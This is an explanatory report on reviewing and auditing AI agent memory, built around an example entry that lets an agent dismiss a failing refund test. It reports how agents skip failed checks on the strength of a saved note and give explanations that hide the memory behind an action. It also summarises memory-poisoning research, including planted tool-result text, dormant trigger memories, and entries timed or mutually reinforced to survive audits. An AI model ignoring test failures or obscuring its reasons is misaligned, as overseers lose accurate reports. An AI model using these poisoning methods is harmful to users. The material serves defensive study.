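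### Files that load everything, and agents that run alone

Review at first read saves no reviewer time when a memory file is always loaded, because every new entry comes up for review at the next session. VS Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines of a user's memory file into every session, whichever project is open. MemoryDojo gives an example with Letta, a memory system that keeps some text always visible to the agent. An instruction about email, planted in session 1, was still at the top of the agent's memory before session 20. Review at first read would presumably have happened in session 2, perhaps during a task that didn't involve email.

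One way around this is to save new entries in a searchable store instead of the always-loaded file. The system could move an entry to the file only after a person has approved it for use in a real task. The agent would fail to apply a few preferences in the meantime, but the reviewer would see each entry when a task called for it.

A middle case is memory that the system searches only once, at the start. In the runs Xu and colleagues studied, Mem0 searched its stored entries using the text of the task and kept the results in the agent's instructions throughout. A gate at that point lets a reviewer see all the results in one batch, next to the task description, before the agent does anything. But the reviewer can't see what will go wrong an hour later, and the flaky-tests entry only becomes dangerous once a test has failed.

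An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask about an entry, so it must either wait, which may waste the night, or proceed without the entry. MemLineage has automated versions of both. When an agent attempts a sensitive action based on untrusted memory, MemLineage can make it wait, or remove the untrusted text from its context and ask it to try again.

Proceeding without an unreviewed entry is usually the cautious choice, but not if the entry is a warning. For example, an agent is more dangerous without a note against ever running a data migration on the live database. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* applies its gate only to actions that change something or have outside consequences. Under that approach, an unattended agent could continue with drafts and tests but stop before the migration. Even then, if a team's agents always run unattended, their entries would stay unreviewed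 indefinitely, and the agents would in effect have no long-term memory.

### When the integration test fails

Three weeks after saving the flaky-tests entry, the agent is changing the code that issues refunds. The task description mentions only refunds, so a search based on it might not return the entry. Then an integration test fails, the agent searches its memory for similar failures, and the gate intercepts the result.

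The reviewer now sees the entry next to a test log in which one order has produced two payments. The attached source shows that three weeks earlier, the test failed once and then passed on unchanged code. The agent will probably use the entry to treat today's failure as known flakiness and submit the change. A reviewer at the time of saving would have had to imagine a case like this, but this reviewer can easily see that today's failure, unlike the earlier one, appeared just after someone changed how refunds work. The reviewer can withhold the entry or cut it down to the original observation, and tell the agent to run the test again.

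This works because the entry was first read during the refund session, and the gate can't guarantee that timing. Suppose the entry had instead come up a week after it was saved, while a developer was correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation. An integration test timed out, and the developer released the entry, reasoning fairly for that task that a spelling correction couldn't have caused the timeout. If that approval were permanent, the refund session would then load the entry without further review.

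A rule that compares the files being changed would distinguish documentation from payment code and trigger a new request for approval. It would miss subtler cases, such as an approval given for one payment change and reused for another. For entries that allow the agent to skip or ignore something, it may be better not to give lasting approval. A person would then decide each time the agent tries to use one, which is tolerable if such entries are rare and the agent asks only when a test has failed.

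## The case for auditing memory afterwards

An auditor can examine the effects a memory entry has had, which a reviewer at a write gate or a first-read gate can only predict. The agent may have loaded the entry in forty sessions before the audit, and the records of those sessions show which test failures the agent dismissed, which changes it submitted, and which of those changes someone later had to repair. Supporters of auditing argue that no earlier check has evidence this good. The agent also never has to wait for approval, even when it runs overnight.

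Auditing also fits how people already behave, since most of the developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed looked at memory only after a bad result. But a bad entry can influence the agent until somebody has a reason to look.

After every turn, Zhang and colleagues' MemoSync collects some evidence of what memory entries have done. It reviews the whole exchange in a separate branch of the conversation and gives each loaded entry one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, nothing in the turn called for it, or it had no visible effect. This review can reveal violations of entries the agent never cited, and the interface marks such findings separately from those based on the agent's own citations. The developer can then open the evidence and make a neglected entry mandatory for the next turn.

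These verdicts show whether the agent followed an entry, but not whether the entry was right. The agent would do better not to follow the flaky-tests entry, so "violated" would be a good result and "shaped" would be the verdict worth investigating.

### Scheduled audits and investigations

A scheduled audit happens on a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a team might spend an hour each month checking the entries the agent added or changed since the last audit, looking for entries that contradict each other, claims about code that has since changed, and permissions to skip a check. This kind of audit can find a bad entry before it does visible damage, and it is the only kind that can find one whose damage nobody has noticed.

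The auditor has no particular failure to explain, though, so much of the work is like reviewing entries before they are saved, but with more entries waiting. Agents read a few entries far more than the rest, so the auditor can use usage records to find those and check them first. Munirathinam's proposed memory format can already select entries for expiry by age, confidence or days since the last read, and an auditor could use the same filters to set unused entries aside.

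An investigator starts from visible harm and traces it back to a memory entry. This usually leaves far fewer entries to check, because only those that were in the agent's context during the affected sessions can have contributed directly. The investigator can also rerun the task without a suspect entry to see whether the agent still makes the same mistake.

A team investigating an agent's behavior may not think to check its memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks why an agent acted as it did and gets a fluent answer that doesn't mention the stored memory behind the action. The team may then fix the wrong thing, for example by changing the model's instructions and leaving the entry in place. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that one method using session logs attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases where a stored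 entry had caused it. They also found that removing entries and rerunning the task identified the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases.

### Records an auditor needs

An auditor needs a log of what the agent wrote and what it read. Many systems have some record of writes, if only the dates on the entries, but without a record of reads nobody can tell which sessions an entry may have affected. Munirathinam logs every search of the memory store, mainly so that an operator can spot somebody extracting large amounts of data. The same log would help an auditor, but it should also record which results reached the context, because an agent can find an entry without loading it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that incident records should show how much authority each activated memory received. For example, the flaky-tests entry does less harm if the agent treats it as one developer's remark than if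 it treats it as a project rule.

The auditor also needs a record of which passages an entry came from, and that record may be incomplete. An agent that condenses a long history into one sentence may cite two passages when the sentence depends on five. An auditor who reads only those two could conclude that the agent invented the rest. To avoid this, the method in *Memory Is a Derivation* uses a keyword search to supplement the cited passages with as many as 12 others from the history before the agent proposed the entry. The auditor then judges the unchanged entry twice, once against the cited passages and once against the larger set. Even if the larger set doesn't support the entry, the history may contain support that the search missed.

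Earlier versions of the memory store show when a claim first appeared. *MemoryDojo* identifies the first entries to contain an attacker's text by comparing snapshots from before and after the session in which the attacker planted it. In a later session, the agent may act on one of those entries and write a new note repeating the claim. With only the current store, an auditor would see two notes that agree and might take the second as confirmation of the first. Auditors also need old versions for a fair rerun, since the agent should have the same memory it had on the day of the failure.

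The auditor also needs to read the whole memory store. In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents with five different memory systems help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits such as a preference for blunt feedback. They then tested how well a program could reconstruct those traits from the full store, and from only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each trait. Recovery was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the full store, and lower through search. The benchmark covers useful facts about users, but the same limit should apply to bad entries. An auditor who relies on the agent's search will miss entries that rank low for the auditor's queries, even if those entries rank first when the agent searches during a later task.

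A team has to set up these records before anything goes wrong. If it turns on read logging the day after a broken release, the log won't cover the session that caused the problem.

### What users of current products can't inspect

Users of many products can't get these records, and some can't see everything the product remembers. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) distinguish visible memory, which the user can view, from internal memory, which a product may keep without showing the user. In June and July 2026 they tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Microsoft's Copilot chat assistant (not GitHub Copilot).

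The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes on topics such as health, family and finances, and mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations without asking the product to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history but left saved memory on, asked the product directly about each attribute, and compared its answers with the visible memory. The invented values were unusual, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess.

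On average, direct questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible memory did. The gap was 34.9 points for Copilot, 31.3 for ChatGPT, 30.1 for Gemini, 9.6 for Replika and zero for Claude. Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes in this test.

Asking a product to list its memories is a poor substitute for inspecting them. Claude's visible memory contained 25.3% of the attributes, but a general question about what it remembered brought up only 6.0%. When asked directly, Copilot responded that it did not have the user's birth date, then gave it in response to a differently worded prompt.

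The test can't show where a product keeps a fact. After Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chat history and the saved memory and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions. Some of what looks like internal memory may be old chat history that the deletion didn't remove. Either way, an auditor can't rule out a bad entry by reading all the visible memory. This should be less of a problem with Claude Code or Hermes, which keep their notes in files.

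A reviewer can read everything in a memory store and still miss a serious fault. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied Lita, a companion agent they had built, which nine colleagues used for about a month. Lita had separate stores for facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. In the last two, the software was supposed to merge repeated observations and raise its confidence in them.

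The merging never happened, because the software split each entry into words at the spaces and merged two entries only if they shared at least three words. Lita wrote its entries in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Across 586 writes to the two stores, confidence stayed at its starting value of 0.3. When a store was full, the software was meant to drop the entry with the lowest confidence, but since all the values were equal, it dropped the oldest entry. It discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits, and kept only 12 of 61 for the person who talked to Lita most.

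The participants could list Lita's memories with a command, but the list didn't show what the software had discarded or whether it had ever reinforced an entry. They rated Lita's recall of past conversations fairly highly, and its recall did work. They rated its understanding of their interests as middling, though this was supposed to draw on one of the broken stores. One of the researchers had checked questionnaire statements against an export of the first-person account without finding the fault. The audit that revealed it four months later required the write logs and the source code.

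The sample was only nine users of one home-made system, and the fault was an ordinary bug, but the same kind of problem could go unnoticed in a coding agent. If the flaky-tests entry in its memory is marked as high confidence, only the write log can show whether that confidence came from ten separate test runs or from the agent repeating its own note ten times.

### Removing an entry and replaying the failure

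A program can use those records to do part of an investigation. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for finding the entries behind a harmful event. It is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Ma and colleagues, which came out in June. The method starts from a set of harmful events, each consisting of a request, the agent's harmful output and the entries the agent had retrieved.

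For each event, the program removes one retrieved entry from the store, runs the retrieval and the agent again on the same request, and measures the change in harm:

influence of entry *m* = harm of the original output − harm of the output without *m*

In the experiments, harm was either 1 or 0, so an influence of 1 means the harm disappeared when the program removed the entry, and 0 means the removal made no difference. If there are several events, the program adds up the results.

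The second score covers the whole store. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares each entry with others of similar meaning:

contradiction score of *m* = sum over its neighbours of (degree of contradiction × similarity)

The program puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

suspicion of *m* = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × contradiction score

The audit program ranks all the entries by how suspicious they are and removes those at the top. It deletes nothing until it has analysed every event, because an early deletion could change the result for a later event.

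Suppose the refund change from the running example has reached customers. The investigator scores the outcome as 1 (harm) if the agent submits the change despite the failed integration test. The store holds four relevant entries, and the agent loaded two of them. The numbers are invented, and each contradiction score is divided by the largest one.

| Entry | Loaded? | Influence | Contradiction score | Suspicion |
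|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration tests are flaky; failures can be ignored | Yes | 1 | 0.72 → 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Every integration test must pass before a release | No | 0 | 1.14 → 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Documentation changes don't need the integration tests | No | 0 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Refund amounts are stored in cents | Yes | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

Without the first entry, the agent reruns the test, sees it fail again and reports it, so the harm falls from 1 to 0. Removing the entry about cents doesn't change the harm. The replay therefore puts the flaky-tests entry at the top. A contradiction shows only that two entries disagree, so if the program ranked entries by contradictions alone, it would first remove the rule about releases, which is sound but conflicts with two other entries.

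Tan and colleagues tested the method on an attack that plants memory entries through ordinary conversation. In a question-answering task, the planted entries made the agent give shifted answer labels whenever a question contained the word "food". In a simulated online shop, they steered requests for toothbrushes towards another product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought that product. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, all from 2024, and no human auditors took part.

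On question answering, where planted entries made up 20% of the store, attack success fell from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o and from 50% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek it fell from 70% to 10%, although another table in the paper lists 0% for the same 20% share. On the shopping task, where planted entries made up 15% of the store, attack success fell from 83.3% to 0% with GPT-4o and from 80% to 0% with the other two models.

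These gains depended on which entries the method removed, not only on how many. On question answering with GPT-4o, removing the same number of entries at random left attack success at 74%, and removing the most frequently retrieved ones left it at 67%. The method also needed both of its scores, since attack success was 32% with the replay score alone and 46% with the contradiction score alone.

The zeros may partly reflect a weight of 0.6 that happens to suit the tasks tested. In the same GPT-4o test, attack success was 34% with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with a weight of 0.8, and this comparison used the same tasks as the paper's main results. A team using the method on its own agent probably shouldn't expect results this good.

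Attack success on the targeted requests also doesn't measure how many sound entries the program removed. Losing them can be a real problem. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up their own memory. The agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so without losing a required good memory in only 56.1%.

### When bad entries support one another

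The method stops working quite suddenly as the share of planted entries grows. On question answering, it worked when up to 20% of entries were planted. At a 25% share, the attack success rate after the audit was 60% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for DeepSeek, and at a 50% share it was between 90% and 100%. On the shopping task, the audit removed the attack completely when 15% of entries were planted, but at a 24% share the attack success rate was still 80% or more.

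Tan and colleagues attribute this to the planted entries reinforcing one another. If the agent retrieves three entries with the same false rule, removing one leaves two that produce the same output, so each of the three gets an influence of 0. The contradiction score also weakens, because a planted entry's neighbours are now other planted entries that are consistent with it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a store in this state may need a rollback or a general clean-up.

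Whether bad entries defeat the replay of a given failure depends on their share of the entries the agent retrieves for that task, not their share of the whole store. Three bad notes about integration tests in a store of a thousand are far less than a quarter of it, but they could still defeat the replay if a search for "integration test failure" returns all three.

Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the procedure can't help with failures nobody detects, and that it may rank the wrong entries if the system doesn't log what it retrieved or if the measure of harm is unreliable. In the experiments, the program could recognise harm from an answer label or a completed purchase. If a refund system paid some customers twice, the error might go unnoticed until the accounts failed to balance.

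### The flaky-tests entry after a broken release

Suppose this happens, and ten days after the release the finance team reports duplicate refunds. A developer traces them to the refund change, then to the session that submitted it. The session log shows that an integration test failed and that the agent dismissed the failure as known flakiness. If there is also a record of what the agent read, the developer can see that it read the flaky-tests entry just before dismissing the failure. Without that record, the developer might conclude that the model is careless and add "take test failures seriously" to its instructions.

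Next, the developer restores the code and memory to their state that day and runs the task several times with the entry and several times without it. A single run without the entry proves little, because a model's output varies between runs. If the agent submits the broken change in nine of ten runs with the entry and one of ten without it, the entry is very likely a cause.

The replay might also show no difference if the agent had already combined the entry with another to produce the rule "Only the unit tests need to pass before a merge", and had loaded both the entry and the rule. Removing only one would leave the other in place, so neither would appear to be responsible. Provenance would show that the rule came partly from the flaky-tests entry, so the developer could remove the two together.

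A person still has to decide what was wrong with the entry. The replay shows that the entry contributed to the mistake, but a sound entry can do that too if the agent misapplies it. The saved source shows that the test failed once and passed once on unchanged code. This supports a note that the test is unreliable, but not permission to ignore failures. The developer can keep the observation, remove the permission, and use the read log to find the other changes that may need checking.

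An audit may also show why the agent saved the entry, because the auditor can compare it with the rest of the store. If the entry came from a downloaded package's contributor guide, the auditor can look for others from the same source. If the auditor finds nothing similar, a hasty generalisation is more likely. But the auditor might find five entries from different weeks, each saved just after a check had failed and each giving a reason to skip that check. That pattern would be a reason to examine what the agent's training or feedback rewards, even though any one of the entries could pass as an honest mistake.

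A scheduled audit in the second week could have found the flaky-tests entry before the refund change. The wording alone should have raised doubts, since it allowed the agent to ignore failures. But if the agent had dismissed two failures by then and both really were caused by a slow machine, a busy auditor could reasonably have taken the usage record as confirming the entry and moved on.

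## How long a bad entry can act before anyone looks

Exposure is more useful to measure in reads than in days, because a bad entry in an always-loaded file can affect dozens of tasks in a week, while one that no session loads for a month has no effect in that time. Exposure here means the number of times a bad entry enters the agent's context before someone removes it. The count excludes the session that produced the entry, which none of the three checks can protect.

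### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent saves 200 entries a week, evenly spread over seven days, and 4 of them are bad. It reads only 40% of its entries, and the share is the same for good and bad ones. It first reads each of these two days after saving it, and then once a day. The numbers are invented.

On average, the agent will read 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 of the week's bad entries. With a perfect reviewer, either gate prevents all bad reads. A write gate stops all four entries before the agent saves them, and a first-read gate stops the 1.6 as they are about to load.

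Suppose a perfect reviewer instead audits all the new entries at the end of the seventh day. By then, the agent has read an entry from day 1 five times, on days 3 through 7. It has read an entry from day 2 four times, and so on, down to none for entries from the last two days.

average reads before the audit = (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 7 = 15/7 ≈ 2.1

bad reads = 1.6 × 15/7 ≈ 3.4

An audit at the end of every day gives a bad entry no time to act, because it checks each entry before the agent first reads it. This has the same effect as reviewing entries before they are saved, but happens a few hours later.

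That result depends on the two-day delay. In an always-loaded file, each new entry loads at the next session. If the agent runs five sessions a day, a bad entry loads twice on average before an audit that evening, and 17 times before an audit at the end of the week. The result also depends on the entries being spread evenly. An attacker who knew the audit day could plant all four entries just after it, which would raise the weekly figure from 3.4 to 8 (1.6 × 5).

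### A reviewer who misses one bad entry in five

If the reviewer catches 80% of bad entries, 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 bad entries get past it at either gate. The agent then reads each of these once a day from day 2 to day 28 after saving, or 27 times.

bad reads in 28 days = 0.2 × 1.6 × 27 ≈ 8.6

With no check, the figure would be 1.6 × 27 = 43.2. The 28-day cut-off matches the standard lifetime of a GitHub Copilot memory. If nothing expires, the entries the reviewer missed add about 2.2 reads every week.

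Weekly audits of the whole store work differently because they check every entry again the following week. Suppose each audit has an independent 80% chance of catching a bad entry. The first audit can't prevent the 3.4 reads that happen before it. One bad entry in five survives that audit, and the agent reads it about 6.9 times before the next one. (The figure is slightly below 7 because the agent hasn't started reading entries saved on the last day before the audit.) One in 25 survives two audits and one in 125 survives three, and the agent reads each surviving entry seven more times a week.

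before the first audit: 1.6 × 15/7 ≈ 3.4

between the first and second: 1.6 × 0.2 × 48/7 ≈ 2.2

after the second: 1.6 × (0.04 + 0.008 + …) × 7 ≈ 0.6

total ≈ 6.2

Weekly audits do better than a single check by an equally fallible reviewer, even though they start later. To match them over 28 days, the reviewer doing the single check would have to catch about 86% of bad entries.

The assumption that the audits are independent is weak. A reviewer who missed an entry because they were tired or skimming may well have a fresh chance of catching it a week later, but if they missed it because it looked right, it will probably look right again. The flaky-tests entry goes through three weekly audits before the refund session. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of missing it, the entry would survive all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but a developer who finds it sensible would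 pass it every time.

At the other extreme, the reviewer misses the same fifth of bad entries at every audit. The entries they catch account for 1.28 × 15/7 ≈ 2.7 reads and the ones they never catch for 0.32 × 27 ≈ 8.6, for a total of about 11.4, which is worse than the gate. Auditing and the gate tie, at about 8.6 reads each, if half of the entries missed at the first audit are ones the reviewer would never recognise.

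| Check | Perfect reviewer | 80%, each audit a fresh chance | 80%, same entries missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| One check at either gate | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Weekly audits of the whole store | 3.4 | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| Daily audits of the whole store | 0 | 0.1 | 8.6 |

The 0.1 for daily audits depends heavily on the assumption that the audits are independent. That assumption is unrealistic, because someone who reads the same few hundred lines every evening doesn't read them afresh each time. A team could make its audits more independent by having different people do them, or by giving the auditor something new to look at, such as the sessions in which the agent used each entry.

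The example also uses the same 80% figure for the reviewer at every review point, although the reviewer has quite different evidence at each.

### How often agents read what they save

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* provides some evidence on the share of entries that agents read. In that paper, 19% of entries surfaced without a deliberate search, well below the 40% in the example.

Data from the game-playing agents in that paper also cast doubt on the assumption that good and bad entries are equally likely to come up. The agents rated each memory's importance when they wrote it, and the system favoured highly rated memories. Memories rated "high" made up 61% of what the agents wrote, but 87% of what surfaced automatically and 91% of what they found by searching. An agent that wrongly thinks it has learned a valuable shortcut would presumably rate it highly. If so, bad entries of that kind are read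 more often than the average entry, and every nonzero figure in the table should be higher.

No study seems to have measured how many days pass between saving an entry and first reading it. *Remembering Is Not Enough* comes closest by recording how old memories are when the system supplies them to an agent, but it measures age as a fraction of the task stream, so the result can't be converted into days. Without that number, it is unclear whether a daily audit would usually happen before the first read, as it does in the example. A team could find out from its own read log, and would probably get different answers for a search-based store and an always-loaded file.

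*MemoryDojo* measures how often an agent later reads a text that an attacker planted in a tool result during the agent's first session. The agent then does ordinary office, travel, banking or Slack tasks without further interference. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and an initially empty memory, some form of the planted text came back in 33 to 90% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used.

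Memories in real use aren't empty, so the researchers also filled the store with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting anything, and used a more varied mix of tasks. The range then fell to between 5 and 44%. For an agent that does ten tasks a day, that would mean from one read every two days to more than four a day. The example's one read a day is within that range.

Much of the drop is probably due to other entries competing for a place in the context. On the same mix of tasks, the planted text came back in 56% of later tasks when Letta's memory started empty and in 8% when it already held the conversations.

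*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents the same test inputs as their stored history grew, and found that they broke safety rules more often. The content of that history mattered more than its order. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a single planted entry competes with more entries for retrieval in a large store, while the store as a whole contains more old material that an agent can apply in the wrong situation. The paper identifies broad searches by meaning as a cause, since they are more likely to retrieve something from an unsuitable past situation.

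The number of harmful reads could therefore rise from month to month even if the agent saves no more bad entries than before. An auditor who checks only new entries each week would miss the rise, because old entries would be causing it.

The timing of reads also affects the comparison. In *MemoryDojo*'s longer runs, of up to 60 sessions, the agent carried out the attacker's aim less often after 31 or more sessions than in the first ten with four of the five systems. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout, which fits with its keeping some text permanently in view. If most entries have their greatest influence early, weekly audits do worse than the example suggests, because they miss the early reads.

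### From a read to an action

In the *MemoryDojo* runs that began with an empty memory, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved the planted text. For Mem0, the rate was 14%. At a rate of one in four, the 3.4 bad reads under a weekly audit would lead to a little under one bad action, and the 8.6 under an imperfect gate would lead to about two.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports much higher rates for planted memories that lie dormant until a related task comes up. When agents retrieved such a memory for a task close to the attacker's goal, they acted on it in 60% of evaluations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. On tasks far from the goal, the whole attack, from planting to action, succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

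Task relevance explains part of the gap between the two papers, and the wording of the planted text also matters. *MemoryDojo* used a second model to rewrite the text to suit each memory system, and with Letta, the share of reads that achieved the attacker's aim rose from 24% to 64%.

A count of reads therefore gives every read the same weight, even though some are more dangerous than others. The agent might read the flaky-tests entry on twenty days of documentation work with no effect, then read it again on the day a refund test fails. An average over all 21 reads would be a poor estimate of the danger of the last one.

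A low rate per task can still affect many runs. After the 50 conversations, agents using a memory system called Memora carried out the attacker's aim in only 5% of later tasks, but they did so at least once in 45% of the runs. Someone who checked a handful of the later tasks would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Attacks that show themselves late

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, following each one over several steps. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the colleague reports that some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour through much of an interaction. Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks in particular could get past tests that judged each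 step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions.

In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack developed. A team that noticed something odd and then saw it go away could easily close the case too soon.

The article gives neither rates nor the number of steps the delays lasted, so its findings can't supply numbers for the example. They also concern the agent's behaviour, which is only one of the things a reviewer can examine. In the article's hypothetical case, someone secretly writes in an employee's notebook that a certain person's requests have already been approved. This has no effect until that person makes a request, but anyone who reads the notebook on the first day can ask who approved the requests.

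For that reason, a long delay postpones any investigation that starts from visible harm, since it can't begin until the attack has worked. But the delay gives scheduled audits that read the entries themselves more time to find the bad one. An entry that waits six weeks for its trigger will face about six weekly audits first, though whether they help again depends on whether the auditor would ever recognise the entry as bad.

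The article concludes that testers should follow an agent across a whole sequence of interactions. That makes sense before release. In daily use, it would mean keeping the read log long enough to connect an action to an entry saved months earlier.

### One entry, several readers

The example so far has had one agent and one store. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes a wider problem using MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory that Cisco disclosed and that has since been fixed. He says the attacker's influence reached persistent memory and other places where the agent looks for trusted instructions, so it could shape the agent's behaviour over time.

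Habler warns that a poisoned memory rarely stays where it started. It may turn up in another user's conversation, or an agent may pass it to a subagent, a helper it starts to do part of a task in the background. He adds that an agent that reads another agent's memory takes on any errors in it. The interview includes no measurements of how far or how fast bad memories spread.

If five developers' agents share a store and each reads a bad entry as often as the agent in the example, the weekly audit allows about 17 bad reads from each week's entries instead of 3.4. The imperfect gate allows 43 instead of 8.6, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

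Deleting a bad entry does not end the exposure if the entry has already been copied. Suppose a subagent copies the flaky-tests claim into its own notes on Tuesday. An audit of the main store on Sunday deletes the original, but the subagent keeps ignoring failed tests. A first-read gate on the main store would prevent this just as well as a write gate would, provided the subagent can get the claim only by reading it there.

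*MemoryDojo* shows that copying also happens within a single store. In 18 to 40% of the tasks where planted text came back, depending on the system, some of that text had spread to other entries after the original write. Usually the original appeared too, and the new versions appeared alone in 1 to 8% of the tasks. With the rewritten attacks, the share of such tasks with spread text was 37 to 63%. In a store like that, the 6.2 in the table would be too low for an auditor who deletes only the original.

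Habler recommends managing memory as strictly as passwords and other secrets, with a record of where each entry came from, explicit authorisation and expiry dates. An expiry date limits exposure to a bad entry even if every reviewer misses it. If entries in the example expired after 7 days, the agent would read each missed one 6 times instead of 27, and the imperfect gate would allow about 1.9 bad reads instead of 8.6, though sound entries would expire too.

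### How common real attacks are

Attackers don't seem to use memory poisoning much so far, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). This is one expert's judgement, not a count of incidents. An attack that takes effect weeks after someone plants it is also easy to miss, so the known cases probably understate the real number.

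Other evidence suggests that the threat isn't purely theoretical. *MemoryDojo* cites a Microsoft security report from February 2026 whose title refers to people manipulating AI memory for profit. *Hidden in Memory* reports manual tests of a sample of its successful attacks on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These tests show that current assistants will store planted text, but not how often anyone outside a laboratory is planting it.

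Success rates in research papers are a poor guide to that question. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that high reported rates came from idealised conditions, and that researchers have done little work on how well the attacks perform in realistic deployments. *MemoryDojo* supports this caution, as it found that reads fell once the store held ordinary conversations.

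For most teams today, the 4 bad entries in 200 would probably be the agent's own mistakes, such as a hasty generalisation from one test run. Nobody has timed those mistakes to fall just after an audit or worded them to survive a search, so the example's assumption that they are evenly spread is fair. That assumption is much less fair for an agent that reads web pages, incoming email or downloaded packages all day, because an outsider can choose both the wording and the timing of a bad entry.

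## Whether a reviewer can recognise a bad entry at each point

The table shows what information a reviewer has at each point. This information affects whether the 80% detection rate assumed in the exposure example is realistic.

| Point | What the reviewer can see | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before saving | The session that produced the entry | The tasks that will later use it |
| First read | The current task and the other entries about to load | The original session, unless the system saved a copy |
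| Audit | What the agent did after reading the entry | Anything the logs didn't record |

No experiment seems to have shown the same entries to the same reviewers at all three points. This comparison therefore relies on studies that each cover one or two of the points, mostly with programs as reviewers.

### Two reviewers and 133 proposed memories

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on human reviewers. It presents GovMem, a system that decides whether something agents have observed should become a lasting memory. GovMem does not treat repetition alone as confirmation, because five agents that agree may all have copied one outdated note.

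The researchers extracted 361 candidate memories from recorded sessions of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and chose 133 for two people to label independently. An automated gate had accepted 11 of these as verified. Another automated policy would have saved 72 that already looked suspicious, and the remaining 50 were borderline.

Each reviewer saw the proposed claim, references to the evidence for it, whether that evidence shared a common source, where the claim was supposed to apply, and any counterevidence the system had found. They could answer "yes" only if all of the following held:

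- the evidence supported the claim
- the support was independent or explicitly verified
- it was clear where the claim applied
- no strong counterexample was visible
- saving the claim wouldn't mislead a future agent

"No" was for claims that were contradicted, outdated or too broad, and for text that wasn't worth keeping, such as a list of files. "Needs review" was for claims that might be useful but left something unresolved, such as whether the evidence was independent.

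The two reviewers gave the same label to 78 of the 133 candidates, or 58.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so Qi and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.208, which implies a chance agreement of about 48%. Two people who assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as these reviewers did, would have agreed on about 64 candidates. The reviewers agreed on 14 more than that, when they could have agreed on up to 69 more.

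This kappa is low, but most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or send it for further review, and both labels keep the entry out of memory for now. The reviewers never both answered "yes" to the same candidate. The result is therefore better than the kappa suggests for a write gate, whose main job is to keep bad entries out.

After resolving the 55 disagreements, the researchers rejected 114 candidates, left 19 as needing review and found none safe to save automatically. They rejected all 11 candidates that the automated gate had accepted, because the supposed verification was usually a routine message from a testing tool, a file listing, a failed edit or the agent's own account of its debugging. A reviewer of the flaky-tests entry could make the gate's mistake by taking the attached test log as proof.

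The zero isn't an estimate of the share of good memories that coding agents produce, because Qi and colleagues picked difficult cases and settled disputes by choosing the narrowest label that was safe. In a separate set of 120 candidates from their own project, people marked about 56% as safe to save. A GPT-5.5 judge did fairly well on that set. Of the candidates it would have saved, about 10% were ones people had not marked as safe.

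It is also unclear how much harm the rejected candidates would have done. The researchers had prepared an experiment to test whether false memories change an agent's later judgements, but had not run it. None of the 133 entries had a final label of safe, so the set can't be used to measure how often a reviewer would wrongly reject a good entry.

### Whether the user agreed

People agree much more often when the question is narrower. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which an assistant suggests a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on to something else without answering. Two people labelled which version each conversation was, with a kappa of 0.91.

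The conversations were written to make the difference clear, so real ones would be harder to judge. In real chatbot conversations that the researchers also analysed, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up 24.3%. Still, the gap between 0.91 and 0.208 suggests that reviewers at a write gate should be given specific questions where possible, such as "Did the user agree to this?", which is easier to answer consistently than "Is this safe to remember?"

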